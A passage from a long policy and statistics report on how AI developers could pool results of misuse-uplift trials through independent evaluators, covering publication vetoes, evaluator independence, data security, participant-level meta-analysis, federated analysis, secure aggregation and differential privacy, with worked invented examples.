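AI developers could accept a similar bargain, in which an institute promises not to pass individual results to a regulator, but the promise should not cover alarming results. A pattern of hard landings across 40 airlines is useful without the airlines' names, but if one model gives novices a fivefold uplift on a dangerous task, a government has to know which model it is. A reasonable exception would let the institute warn officials about a single trial whose result exceeds a threshold fixed in advance.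 Pooling also hides an airline far better than it would hide a developer, because a monthly aviation total covers thousands of flights a day, while a pool of uplift trials might contain only five.

### Access and independence

A voluntary pool may attract mainly the developers with the least to hide, and those that join can change their minds. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check midway through METR's assessment, which would have covered how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But a pledge to work with an auditor doesn't oblige a company to hand over its uplift trials. The third party can publish which developers it invited, which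 declined and how many trials each developer withdrew. Readers could then calculate bounds on the bias, but only a law or a condition of government contracts would bring in a developer determined to stay out.

The third party also depends on developers for its material. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR's *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026, so METR has little need for developers' fees. But it still needs access to companies, and it notes that criticising redactions could affect that access in future. Anthropic's criteria for independence require that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it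 financially or operationally, but any evaluator that works inside a company depends on it for permission to return.

A government institute is harder to shut out, since a developer has other reasons to stay on good terms with the government. But it faces a different pressure, because ministers may want AI companies to invest in the country. A multi-year agreement that requires a public explanation if either side ends it early would protect both kinds of body from quiet retaliation.

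### Vetoes over publication

Anthropic's control over METR's findings varied a lot during 2026. To evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, METR (2026) had results from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days with the model. It drafted a summary that Anthropic could edit, then approved the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review.

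| METR's work | Evidence it used | Developers' rights over the text | What they used them for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-company risk report, early 2026 | Internal models and non-public evidence | Approve disclosure of non-public evidence | Some redactions; METR notes any that mattered |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 summary, September | Mostly information supplied by Anthropic | Review and edit | METR accepted the final text |
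| Misalignment review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact | No redactions; minor changes after feedback |
| Acceleration assessment, November | Eleven weeks of access to staff and internal data | Redact non-public information | Redacted most of the key evidence |

The veto was the strongest right in the table but led to no redactions, while the weaker right to redact led to extensive ones. A likely explanation is that the November team had seen far more that was worth redacting. The veto may still have made reviewers more cautious about what they wrote, though nobody can observe this.

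A pooling agreement could fix publication rights before any developer knows the result. The third party would publish by default, and developers would have perhaps 30 days to object to specific details on grounds listed in the agreement, such as an information hazard or a trade secret. They could not object to publication of the pooled effect, its interval, the number of trials or a description of what was redacted. Some developers would refuse those terms, but those that accepted could not wait to see the estimate before deciding whether to allow its publication.

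### Theft and rivalry between countries

A single store of several developers' hazardous tasks would be valuable to criminals and foreign intelligence services. METR (2026) reported two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

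The best protection against theft is for an institute to hold little worth stealing. It could read rubrics on each developer's premises and keep only the coded features of each task, the effect estimates and their standard errors. Someone who stole that file would learn roughly how much several models helped people, but not how to carry out the tasks. Cryptographic methods can produce the pooled result without even showing the third party the results of individual trials, although somebody still has to check that each developer entered accurate figures.

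Governments may also distrust one another's institutes. A US developer might not want ten governments to see its results, and China, which has several leading developers, doesn't belong to the network. For simple inverse-variance pooling, the institutes don't have to share individual trials. If one country's institute pooled trials A and B, it would get a log ratio of 0.392 with a standard error of 0.24. A second institute could combine those two numbers with trial C and get 0.487, the same as pooling all three trials directly. Because of the subtraction problem, the first institute would need at least three secret trials of its own. Estimating how much effects vary between trials would require a few more totals from each country.

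This solves the arithmetic of pooling, but each institute still has to trust that the others checked their data. They could begin by exchanging staff to observe one another's checks, or by all analysing the same invented data set and comparing answers.

### Results that outsiders cannot check

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Cotra is discussing the loss of human control over AI, which researchers have no settled way to measure and about which companies rarely make structured claims that anyone could verify or refute. Cotra worries that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" in these conditions.

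Cotra's objection is weaker against pooled uplift trials. A risk ratio with a standard error is a structured claim, and statisticians have had standard methods for combining such claims for decades. But choosing the tasks, and deciding whether two of them are similar enough to pool, requires judgement. The objection applies fully to those decisions if an institute keeps its reasons for them secret.

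One remedy is to copy the Medtronic arrangement and give the same confidential data to a second team, appointed by another body, that doesn't see the first team's answer until both have finished. If the teams disagree about which tasks to pool, readers can see how much the estimate depends on that decision. The second team would catch mistakes and biased choices in the analysis but not false data, because both teams would start from the same files.

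Analysts often test a pooled result by repeating the analysis with each trial left out in turn. Publishing all of those results here would let readers recover every trial by subtraction. The two teams could instead state only whether leaving out any single trial would change the conclusion. For the pool of A, B and C, they would say yes, because leaving out B alone widens the interval to include "no effect". Readers would learn that the finding depended on a single trial, but not which one.

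## What participant-level data add, and why they are hard to share

A third party can calculate the average uplift from every trial's effect and standard error, but it usually needs participant-level data to work out whether AI helped beginners more than experts, or what the average would have been if every team had treated dropouts the same way. Medical researchers call a synthesis of such data an individual-participant-data meta-analysis, and they have two ways of doing it.

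### Two-stage and one-stage analysis

In a two-stage analysis, the analyst runs the same calculation on each trial's records separately, then pools the results. Burke, Ensor and Riley (2016), in *Meta-analysis using individual participant data*, set out the equations. For a pass-or-fail task, the analyst first fits this model to each trial i:

log odds of success for person j = αᵢ + θᵢ × xᵢⱼ

Here x is 1 for a person with AI and 0 for a person without it, αᵢ is the log odds of success without AI in trial i, and θᵢ is the log odds ratio. The analyst then pools the estimates of θᵢ with the usual random-effects weights.

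A one-stage analysis fits a single multilevel model to all the records at once:

log odds of success for person j in trial i = αᵢ + (θ + uᵢ) × xᵢⱼ

Now θ is the average log odds ratio, and uᵢ is trial i's deviation from that average, drawn from a normal distribution with variance τ². Each trial keeps its own α, so the model never compares AI users in an easy trial with unaided people in a hard one. If the outcome is a score, the score replaces the log odds in both equations, and an error term is added for each person.

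One-stage and two-stage pooling give nearly the same answer when the trials are fairly large and the analyst makes the same assumptions. They can differ when trials are small, because two-stage pooling treats each estimate as normally distributed with a known standard error. In *Two-stage or not two-stage?*, Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2023) recommend the one-stage method if most trials have fewer than about 20 to 30 people per group, or fewer than about ten successes in a group. Anthropic's groups of 8 to 10 people are well below the first threshold, and the largest laboratory trial is below the second, since only nine people achieved its main outcome.

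In seven medical trials with very few events, Riley and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.31 from the two-stage method and 1.91 from the one-stage method, though both intervals were very wide and included 1. With larger trials, any disagreement usually has another cause. In a review of vitamin D with 10,933 participants, the odds ratio was 0.80 with the two-stage method and 0.88 with the one-stage method, but the gap disappeared when Riley and colleagues used the same τ² in both.

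For a single pass-or-fail outcome, an analyst can fit the one-stage model without a file of participant records. If 20 of 50 people passed with AI and 10 of 50 passed without it, the analyst can write out all 100 rows from those numbers. Developers of very small trials could therefore make the better method possible just by publishing these four counts.

### One set of rules for every trial

Participant-level data are more useful when teams have analyzed their trials differently. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions. The difference in cell-culture success had a p-value of 0.059 when the researchers counted everyone and 0.025 when they counted only the 128 who attended regularly. The risk ratio barely changed (1.25 against 1.28), but anyone sorting trials by statistical significance would classify this one differently.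 If one team reports only on everyone and another only on regular attenders, an analyst with both sets of records can apply the same rule to both trials. Counting everyone is usually safer, because access to AI may affect who drops out.

The analyst can also standardise the definition of success. Suppose the pass mark in the tax trial had been 50 instead of 65. If scores follow a bell curve, about 69% of the AI group and 46% of the internet-only group would have passed, and the risk ratio would have been 1.5 instead of 2.0. With the individual scores, the analyst could calculate these figures without assuming a bell curve. Completion dates would let the analyst compare an eight-week trial with a four-week one by counting who had succeeded after four weeks. That could matter, since people with AI in the laboratory trial succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

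Records are especially valuable when each person answers many questions. Imagine two groups of ten people who each answer 12 questions, giving 120 answers per group. If any two answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the group's average is larger than it would be for independent answers by this factor:

1 + (12 − 1) × 0.2 = 3.2

The 120 answers then carry only about as much information as 38 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.05 they would carry as much as 77, so an outsider who has to guess the correlation could easily get the trial's weight wrong by a factor of two. An analyst with the records can estimate the correlation by fitting a model with a term for each person and each question. Zhang and colleagues used models of this kind to study how their participants behaved.

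### Who benefits from AI

A government might worry more about a model that helps beginners than about one that helps people with PhDs. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that the effect of AI on cell culture depended on participants' nonverbal reasoning (p = 0.90), earlier biology experience (p = 0.27) or earlier experience with AI (p = 0.12).

These tests could easily have missed a real difference. Kelly and colleagues estimate that such tests need four times the usual sample, so it would take about four trials of this size to examine the question as precisely as one trial examines the main effect. The participants' biology experience also varied too little, since 84% of them scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale.

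If we compare only the trials' averages to see whether uplift is larger where participants have more experience, we can get the opposite of the right answer. In these three invented trials of the tax task, the gain is the number of points AI adds to the average score.

| Trial | Share with accounting experience | Gain for beginners | Gain for experienced people | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
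| D | 20% | 6 | 2 | 5.2 |
| E | 50% | 12 | 8 | 10.0 |
| F | 80% | 18 | 14 | 14.8 |

Beginners gained 4 points more than experienced people in every trial. But a straight line fitted to only the shares and the average gains would suggest that AI adds 18 points for experienced people and 2 for beginners. The line is misleading because something else differed between the trials. Perhaps trial F used a newer model. Real uplift trials could produce the same pattern, since the main published trials of novices used models from 2025, while Anthropic's 2026 trials tested newer models on people with PhD-level training.

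Statisticians call this aggregation bias. Siegel, Koopmeiners and colleagues (2025), in *Examining covariate-specific treatment effects in individual participant data meta-analysis*, give an example from trials of blood-pressure treatment. The treatment effect had a statistically significant relation to patients' average age across trials, but no clear relation to age within trials (average slope −0.036, interval −0.19 to 0.12).

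Having the records doesn't automatically prevent the mistake. If trials D, E and F each had 100 people, an analyst who put all 300 records in one file and compared the two kinds of people would find a gain of 9.6 points for beginners and 10.4 for experienced people, which is still the wrong way round. Hua, Burke and colleagues (2016), in *One-stage individual participant data meta-analysis models*, argue that a model has to separate the relation within trials from the relation across them. One way to do that is:

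effect of AI for person j in trial i = θ + a × z̄ᵢ + b × (zᵢⱼ − z̄ᵢ) + uᵢ

Here z is 1 for an experienced person and 0 for a beginner, and z̄ᵢ is the share of experienced people in the trial. In the example, a is 16 and b is −4. Only b describes how experience changes the effect of AI on people in the same trial. (The full model should also let experience affect unaided scores differently in each trial.)

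*Estimating individualized treatment effects using an individual participant data meta-analysis* reports simulations in which this separation made little difference. But it has almost no drawbacks, and few analysts seem to do it. Siegel and colleagues cite a review of 100 participant-level meta-analyses, of which only 15% reported doing it.

A trial that recruited only one kind of person cannot show whether AI helps some kinds of people more than others, whatever model is used to analyze it. *A framework for identifying treatment-covariate interactions in individual participant data network meta-analysis* points out that such a trial contributes nothing to the comparison within trials. This seriously limits uplift research, because most teams recruit either novices or experts. Even complete records from ten more novice-only trials would not show whether experts benefit more. OpenAI's early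 trial, with 50 PhDs and 50 students, is one of the few whose records could help.

### How much difference the records make in medicine

Medical researchers have often compared syntheses of published summaries with syntheses of participant-level data. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing the Overall Result and Interaction in Aggregate Data Meta-Analysis*, found 204 pairs of such syntheses, with both members of each pair addressing the same question. In 187 pairs (92%), both syntheses gave an effect in the same direction. Of the other 17 pairs, eight favoured the treatment only in the synthesis of summaries, and nine only in the synthesis of participant-level data.

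The two kinds of review differed more on which patients benefit. Those with participant-level data ran 544 tests for differences in effect between types of patient, and 44 were statistically significant. Those with summaries ran 68 tests, and three were significant. Running more tests explains some of that gap. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about 27 significant results in 544 tests, so many of the 44 may be false. It would also produce about three in 68 tests, which is as many as the reviews with summaries found.

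Tierney, Fisher and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of aggregate and individual participant data approaches to meta-analysis*, examined 18 reviews of cancer treatments. For a single trial, the hazard ratio (which compares death rates) calculated from the published report could differ from the participant-level result by about 30% in either direction. Pooled results were closer, but even where the published data were extensive, the pooled hazard ratio could favour the new treatment by 10% too much or the control by 5% too much.

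Part of the improvement came from having more trials. Tierney and colleagues could calculate a result from published reports for only 127 of the 238 trials, while the original reviewers had obtained participant-level data for 196. Many of the other trials were unpublished or had been published without a usable survival result.

If every uplift trial reported full summaries, participant-level data would probably change the average effect very little. Tudur Smith and colleagues cite an earlier review of 25 comparisons between the two kinds of data in medicine, in which summaries tended to overstate the effect, usually by a small amount. Participant-level data also don't make different tasks comparable. A multilevel model that combined participants from Zhang and colleagues' study with those from Hong and colleagues' would still average computer-based tasks with laboratory work.

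### How often researchers obtain the data

Requests for participant-level data often fail, even in medicine. Nevitt, Marson and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring changes over time and characteristics associated with data retrieval*, examined 760 participant-level meta-analyses. Only 25% had data from every eligible participant, and 43% had data from at least 80% of them. They found no good evidence that retrieval had improved over time. One epilepsy group with 20 years' experience of requesting data saw its success rate fall from 83% to 65%. Kelley and Kelley (2016), in *Retrieval of Individual Participant Data for Exercise Meta-Analyses*, requested data from 29 studies and received usable data from eight.

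Smaller reviews did much better. Of those with two to five eligible studies, 71% obtained all the data, compared with 6% of those with 31 to 40. This is mildly encouraging for uplift research, where an analyst might need data from only five teams. Reviews that offered contributors authorship or membership of a collaborative group had over three times the odds of getting at least 80% of the data, although such credit probably matters less to an AI company than to an academic.

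Most of the reviews with missing data gave no specific reason for it. The most common reasons given were that the reviewers couldn't reach the original researchers (18%), that the researchers refused (13%) and that the data were lost or destroyed (11%). Only 3% mentioned ethical or ownership restrictions. Ownership and security would probably come up far more often in uplift trials.

An incomplete collection can also be biased if the teams that share their records had different results from those that refuse. It is better to include the refusing teams' trials using their published summaries, as 35% of the incomplete reviews did. The two-stage method makes this easy because it reduces every trial to an effect and a standard error before pooling.

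### Recognising people in a small trial

Removing names doesn't make a small trial anonymous. Zhang and colleagues list the education of the ten people who answered their written and multiple-choice questions, one line per person. No two lines match, and one gives the narrow specialism of a master's degree. The paper also says that most of those participants were staff who worked in person, so a colleague could probably recognise several of them.

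The list does little harm by itself because it isn't linked to anyone's results. If the researchers released a file with these descriptions beside the scores, the colleague could look up how each person did. Replacing the descriptions with two education categories would reduce the risk. Six of the ten had no education beyond a bachelor's degree, and four had a master's degree or were studying for one, so each line in the file would fit at least four people.

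Participants in expert trials are harder to anonymize, because only a handful of people may share a given speciality, employer and type of degree, and they are likely to know one another. If a trial had only ten specialists, even "virologist at a university" might be too precise. A low score could embarrass a professional who was identified, but a high score on a weapons-related task could be worse, since it would reveal that person's dangerous skill to anyone looking to recruit or threaten someone who has it.

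### Transcripts and written plans

Unlike most medical data sets, transcripts and written plans from uplift trials might contain hazardous information. Transcripts can also include personal remarks that identify the writer. Zhang and colleagues told participants to keep identifying information out of their notes, but someone would still have to check them.

Checking takes a long time. People with AI in the laboratory trial each wrote an average of 23 prompts a day and attended about 37 sessions, or roughly 65,000 prompts in total. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each would need almost 550 hours for the prompts alone, without the models' replies. An AI system could do much of the sorting, but an expert would have to check a sample, and the developer would have to accept the risk of a missed passage.

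### Consent and contracts

Participants may have agreed to take part in one company's study without agreeing to let a competitor or a government read their conversations. Kelly and colleagues recommend consent forms that let people accept some uses of their data and refuse others. For an uplift trial, the form could ask separately about scores, background and transcripts, and say whether the data might go to a safety institute, another developer or the public. Teams have to get this consent before the trial, because afterwards they would need to find everyone again, and those who can't be found or who refuse may differ from the rest.

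Contracts can also restrict data sharing. Outside firms recruited the participants and graded the plans in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 trial, so several companies might have to approve a transfer. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study agreed not to share the confidential test questions outside the study, and transcripts will often quote those questions. A contract that allows the release of scores but not of questions or answers would avoid much of this problem.

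### Dividing the record into layers

A developer can share some parts of participant-level data and withhold others. The table divides each participant's record into four layers.

| Layer | Example from the tax trial | What an analyst can do with it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group and score | AI group; 72 out of 100; attended throughout | Apply one pass mark and one dropout rule; see the true spread of scores; handle repeated answers, if there is a row for each | The highest score may itself be sensitive |
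| Coarse background | No accounting training; uses AI weekly | Test who benefits; adjust for groups that differ by chance | Recognising people in a small trial |
| Step-level progress | Finished the income section but not deductions | Find where AI helps; compare only the steps that two trials share | Shows where people still fail with AI |
| Transcripts and written work | Conversation with the AI system; completed return | Study how AI helped; regrade the work | Hazardous content, privacy, contracts and the cost of checking |

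The group-and-score layer offers the most benefit relative to its risk. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 trial, it would be a list of 8 to 10 scores per group, from which analysts could work out what "±" means and whether one person did far better than the rest. A developer that considers the highest score too sensitive to publish could give the list to a safety institute. Each row needs an arbitrary number for the person, so that an analyst can tell which answers belong together, but it doesn't need a name or job title.

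Adding participants' backgrounds to the file makes it much more useful but also much easier to trace to individuals. The developer could instead run the test itself and release only the result. In trials D, E and F, each team would report that experienced people gained 4 points less than beginners, with a standard error, and an analyst would pool the three differences by inverse variance. This is a two-stage analysis, with the first stage run on the developer's computers. Riley and colleagues note that the two-stage method suits data that cannot leave the institution holding them. The method works only if the teams agree beforehand on what counts as "experienced" and fit the same model.

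## Computing a joint result without sharing the records

Developers who each run the same model on their own records and release only summary results are already doing a simple form of federated analysis. More advanced versions give the answer an analyst would get from a single file of every participant's record, without anyone creating that file.

### Linear regression from a few totals

Suppose developers G and H each run a tiny version of the tax trial, with these scores:

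| Developer | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| G | 60, 50 | 50, 40 |
| H | 80, 60, 70 | 60, 40, 50 |

An analyst wants to fit the equation score = a + b × x, where x is 1 for a person with AI and 0 for a person without it. Here a is the average score without AI, and b is the gain from AI. Each developer puts its data into a table X, with one row per person and two columns (a 1 for everybody, then x), and a list of scores y. It then calculates three products, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns:

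- XᵀX, which here contains the number of people and the number with AI
- Xᵀy, which contains the total of all the scores and the total for people with AI
- yᵀy, the sum of the squared scores

The developers send only these figures, and the analyst adds them up.

| | People | People with AI | Total score | Total score with AI | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 4 | 2 | 200 | 110 | 10,200 |
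| H | 6 | 3 | 360 | 210 | 22,600 |
| Both | 10 | 5 | 560 | 320 | 32,800 |

The best-fitting a and b solve two equations:

10a + 5b = 560

5a + 5b = 320

So a is 48 and b is 16. The standard error comes from the sum of squares, 32,800. Subtracting 48 × 560 and 16 × 320 leaves 800, which is the variation the equation doesn't explain. Dividing by 8 (ten people minus two coefficients) gives a variance of 100, and the standard error of b is √(100 × (1/5 + 1/5)), or 6.3. Anyone with all ten scores in one spreadsheet would get the same figures, because a sum over ten people doesn't depend on who adds up which part. A real analysis would give each trial its own unaided average, which takes one more column in X. The gain is then still 16, and its standard error falls to 5.7.

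Pooling the two developers' separate estimates gives a different answer. G estimates a gain of 10 with a standard error of 7.1, and H estimates 20 with a standard error of 8.2. Inverse-variance pooling would give a gain of 14.3, with 57% of the weight on G. G gets more weight despite having fewer people because its four scores happen to lie close together. The joint regression estimates one spread from all ten people and gives G 40% of the weight, which is more sensible unless participants really do vary more in one trial than in the other.

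Luo, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *DLMM as a lossless one-shot algorithm*, extended this method to mixed models, which would let the effect of AI differ between trials. They tested it on the length of hospital stays among 47,756 COVID-19 patients at 538 hospitals. They also had the full records, and the effects, standard errors and variances between hospitals matched those calculated from the records directly. They then applied the method to 120,609 patients in 11 databases from the US, Spain and South Korea, with each database sending its totals only once.

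In a small trial, totals can still reveal individual scores. If scores are whole numbers, only three sets of scores fit G's figures, with its two AI participants scoring 60 and 50, 56 and 54, or 62 and 48. If the analyst added a column for people with PhDs and G had only one, the matching entry in Xᵀy would be that person's exact score. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a formal privacy guarantee, and suggest that contributors check for counts below five before sending totals. A trial with eight people per group would often fail that check if the analyst included participants' backgrounds.

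### Logistic models and DataSHIELD

Pass-or-fail outcomes usually require several exchanges. In a logistic model, each record's contribution depends on the coefficients that the analyst is trying to find, so the analyst has to start with a guess and improve it:

1. The coordinator sends the current coefficients to every holder.
2. Each holder uses them to predict each participant's chance of success, p. It returns a score vector (the sum of x × (outcome − p), which shows how far the predictions miss) and an information matrix (the sum of x × xᵀ × p × (1 − p), which shows how much the data can tell about each coefficient).
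3. The coordinator adds up the holders' figures and calculates new coefficients = old coefficients + (total information)⁻¹ × total score vector.
4. They repeat these steps until the coefficients stop changing.

For the 100-person tax trial, the estimated odds ratio starts at 1 and reaches 2.23, 2.64 and 2.67 after the first three rounds. Analyzing the full records directly also gives 2.67, and the result would be the same if several developers each held some of the 100 records. This simple comparison needs only four counts per trial, so the iterative method is useful only when the model includes participants' experience or test scores.

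DataSHIELD, a free software project that began in 2009, does these calculations. *Data harmonization and federated analysis of population-based studies* describes how it repeats the exchange until the estimates converge. According to *DataSHIELD* (Avraam, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), the results are in most cases mathematically identical to those from pooled records. Analysts can use only approved commands, which don't let them view individual rows. *Associations of Maternal Educational Level, Proximity to Green Space During Pregnancy* used DataSHIELD to study children's body mass index in 18 birth cohorts. The study fitted a one-stage regression with a separate baseline for each cohort because the software did not yet offer mixed models.

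Newer methods cover two problems that are common in uplift trials. *A privacy-preserving and computation-efficient federated algorithm for generalized linear mixed models* (Yan, Zachrison and colleagues, 2023) handles correlated records, such as many answers from one person. *Federated Time‐to‐Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD* (Svennblad, Delcoigne and colleagues, 2026) shows how to analyse the time until an event by dividing time into intervals and counting the events in each. This avoids sharing individual dates, which the standard model usually requires because it compares each person who has an event with everyone still waiting for one at every site. Analysts could use the same approach to test whether AI helps people succeed sooner at a laboratory task.

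#### How accurate DataSHIELD was in a small test

*Capability and accuracy of usual statistical analyses in a real-world setting* (Jégou, Bachot and colleagues, 2024) tested DataSHIELD on a synthetic version of 315 breast cancer patients' records, split between three virtual hospitals, and compared the results with those from the whole file. Means and standard deviations were identical, but medians differed by more than 5% for five of 25 variables because the researchers had averaged the hospitals' medians, which doesn't generally give the overall median.

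Their regressions did less well, but the researchers fitted a separate model at each hospital and pooled the estimates, so these results don't test the iterative method. In one survival model with 25 events, a hazard ratio of 4.72 in the full data became infinite in the pooled version. This is another reason to fit a one-stage model when trials are small.

The privacy filters caused more trouble. By default, DataSHIELD blocks a table if any category contains only one or two people, which affected 28 of the 48 categorical variables. Jégou and colleagues bypassed this filter by tripling every record and dividing the results by three, which protected no one. The filter would also block a table from an uplift trial in which three of eight people passed with AI and one of eight passed without it.

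Another filter limits the number of coefficients in a model to about a third of the number of people at a site. A trial with 16 people could contribute to a model with at most five coefficients, which is one too few for a model with separate baselines for five trials and one AI effect. Only the data holder can relax these limits, so developers would have to agree on the settings before the analysis. Looser settings would expose their participants to more risk.

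Filters also can't stop every attack. Svennblad and colleagues assume that analysts may be curious but follow the rules. They note that a malicious analyst could in theory reconstruct some records through an unusual sequence of commands. DataSHIELD keeps a permanent log of every command, so a data holder could discover the attack, though perhaps only afterwards.

### Adding up secret numbers

Federated analysis hides participants' records from the coordinator but not each developer's overall result. Anyone who received G's totals could calculate that AI added 10 points in its trial. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that also hides each developer's totals and reveals only their sum. Researchers developed it mainly to train AI models on data held by many users, as the title of *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) suggests.

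Take the invented trials A, B and C, whose weights multiplied by their effects are 1.25, 5.56 and 3.60. Each pair of developers privately agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. Suppose A and B choose 40, A and C choose 15, and B and C choose 70:

| Developer | Secret figure | Masks | Figure sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.25 | + 40 + 15 | 56.25 |
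| B | 5.56 | − 40 + 70 | 35.56 |
| C | 3.60 | − 15 − 70 | −81.40 |
| Sum | 10.41 | 0 | 10.41 |

The masks cancel, and the coordinator learns only the total. The developers repeat the process with new masks for their weights, which add up to 21.36. Dividing 10.41 by 21.36 gives the usual pooled log ratio of 0.487. Real systems use very large whole numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock, so a masked figure on its own reveals nothing about the original.

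With only two developers, the method can't hide either one's figure from the other. If A and B learn that their total is 6.81, A can subtract its own 1.25 and find B's 5.56. No encryption can prevent this, because each developer needs only the total and its own figure to do the subtraction.

Even three developers may be too few if they compute several totals. To estimate τ² by the simple method, they would also need the sums of w × y² and of w². The developer of trial A could subtract its own figures from all four totals and solve for the other two trials' figures. It would learn that those trials had standard errors of 0.3 and 0.5, and that their ratios were either 1.65 and 2.46 (the true values) or 2.04 and 1.37. To prevent this, the pool needs either more developers or more elaborate cryptography that could keep these totals secret and reveal only the final estimate.

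A developer that drops out causes another problem. If C never sends its figure, the other two masked figures add up to 91.81, because the masks of 15 and 70 haven't cancelled. In the standard protocol, the participants hold shares of one another's secrets, so they can reconstruct the missing masks. Each participant also adds a private mask, and *LightSecAgg* (2021) explains that this is in case a message is late rather than lost. Without the private mask, a coordinator that had already reconstructed C's shared masks could unmask C's figure when it arrived.

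*Secure Aggregation for Buffered Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2021) gives the limit as N > D + T, where N is the number of participants, D is how many can drop out and T is how many can collude without learning the others' figures. With three developers, the protocol still works if one drops out, but the total then covers only two trials, so each remaining developer can subtract its own result to get the other's. In a small pool, it is safer to cancel the calculation and start again. Recovering from dropouts is also the most demanding part of the protocol when there are many users, according to *DisAgg* (2026), but this would hardly matter for five companies.

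### Adding noise to protect individuals

Neither method stops a published result from revealing something about a participant. Someone who knew nine of ten scores could work out the tenth from an exact average. Differential privacy prevents this by adding calibrated random noise. With a privacy parameter ε, changing one person's record can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

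Suppose ten people have scores between 0 and 1. Changing one score can move the mean by at most 1/10. The usual method draws noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, with this standard deviation:

noise SD = √2 × (largest change from one person) / ε

For ε = 1, the added noise has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.1, or about 0.14. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.13, the standard error of their mean without the noise is 0.13/√10, or about 0.04. The noise is more than three times as large as the sampling error, and it reduces the trial's weight to about a thirteenth of what it would otherwise be.

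In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, people with the model averaged 38 percentage points more than the internet-only group. If the trial had ten people per group and its "±" meant a standard deviation, the approximate 95% interval for that difference would be 27 to 49 points. Adding noise at ε = 1 would widen the interval to about 8 to 68. Publishing a noisy mean for each group would be even less useful for calculating a ratio, because noise alone would have about a 4% chance of pushing the internet-only group's 25% below zero.

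The trade-off improves quickly with more people, because the noise shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample size, while the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

| People | Standard error | Noise SD (ε = 1) | Combined error | Increase over the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.041 | 0.141 | 0.147 | 3.6 times |
| 50 | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 1.8 times |
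| 100 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.019 | 1.5 times |
| 1,000 | 0.0041 | 0.0014 | 0.0043 | 1.06 times |

The two sources of error are equal at about 118 people. Few misuse trials have that many in each group.

Raising ε to 10 would cut the noise tenfold, but one person's record could then change the probability of a result by a factor of about 22,000, which is a very weak privacy guarantee. *Differentially Private Distributed Inference for Multicenter Clinical Studies* (Papachristou and Rahimian, 2024) simulated several centres jointly analysing data from AIDS trials and a group of cancer patients. The method came close to the noise-free result at an ε between 1 and 10, which is encouraging near 1 but much less so near 10.

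The accuracy of the pooled result also depends on where the noise is added. Suppose five trials each have ten people with AI. If a trusted party averages all 50 scores and adds noise once, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.028. If each trial adds noise to its own mean before sending it, the noise in the average of the five means has a standard deviation of 0.141/√5, or 0.063. This is more than twice as large, and the ratio grows with the square root of the number of trials. But adding noise at each site means that nobody outside a trial sees its exact mean.

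Developers could get some of both benefits by each adding a small share of the noise before secure aggregation, so that the total has roughly the right amount. But each developer knows its own share and can subtract it from the total, so the shares have to be slightly larger to compensate.

An analyst who pools noisy results has to account for the noise when weighting them. *Model Agnostic Differentially Private Causal Inference* (2025) therefore gives larger weights to studies with weaker privacy constraints. A group of 100 people normally gets ten times the weight of a group of ten, but with noise at ε = 1 it would get 59 times as much, so small trials would contribute almost nothing to the pooled result.

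Privacy losses also add up. If a developer releases ten statistics about the same people at ε = 1 each, the overall guarantee weakens to ε = 10, and every round of an iterative regression counts as another release. For groups of 8 to 10 people, publishing fewer details or letting a safety institute hold the records would be better than using differential privacy.

### What each method hides

Developers have at least three things to hide: participants' records from the other parties, individuals from readers of the published result, and hazardous content from everyone who doesn't need it. The table includes trusted hardware, a processor with a protected area (often called a secure enclave) designed so that even the machine's owner can't inspect it.

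| Method | Hides records from the other parties? | Hides individuals in the published result? | Hides hazardous content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated analysis | Yes, unless small groups reveal them | No | Transcripts stay where they are, but someone must check the summaries |
| Secure aggregation | Yes, along with each holder's totals if the pool is large enough | No | Same as federated analysis |
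| Noise added at each site | Yes, within the limit set by ε | Yes | No |
| Noise added once by a trusted party | No, that party needs exact figures | Yes | No |
| Trusted hardware | Yes, if the hardware is secure | No | Only if the approved program cannot output any |

Adding noise does little to protect hazardous content, because differential privacy preserves facts about groups. If nearly everyone in a large trial failed at the same step, the noisy result would still show it. A developer could avoid sharing transcripts by running an agreed program on them itself and returning only counts, such as how many participants asked the AI to check their work. Somebody would have to read the program before it ran, since careless or malicious code could return the text itself.

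### False figures and mismatched tasks

None of these methods shows that a developer entered true figures, and secure aggregation makes false ones harder to catch. *SAFELearning* (2021) describes the same weakness in AI training, where encryption can hide erroneous values that a participant submits.

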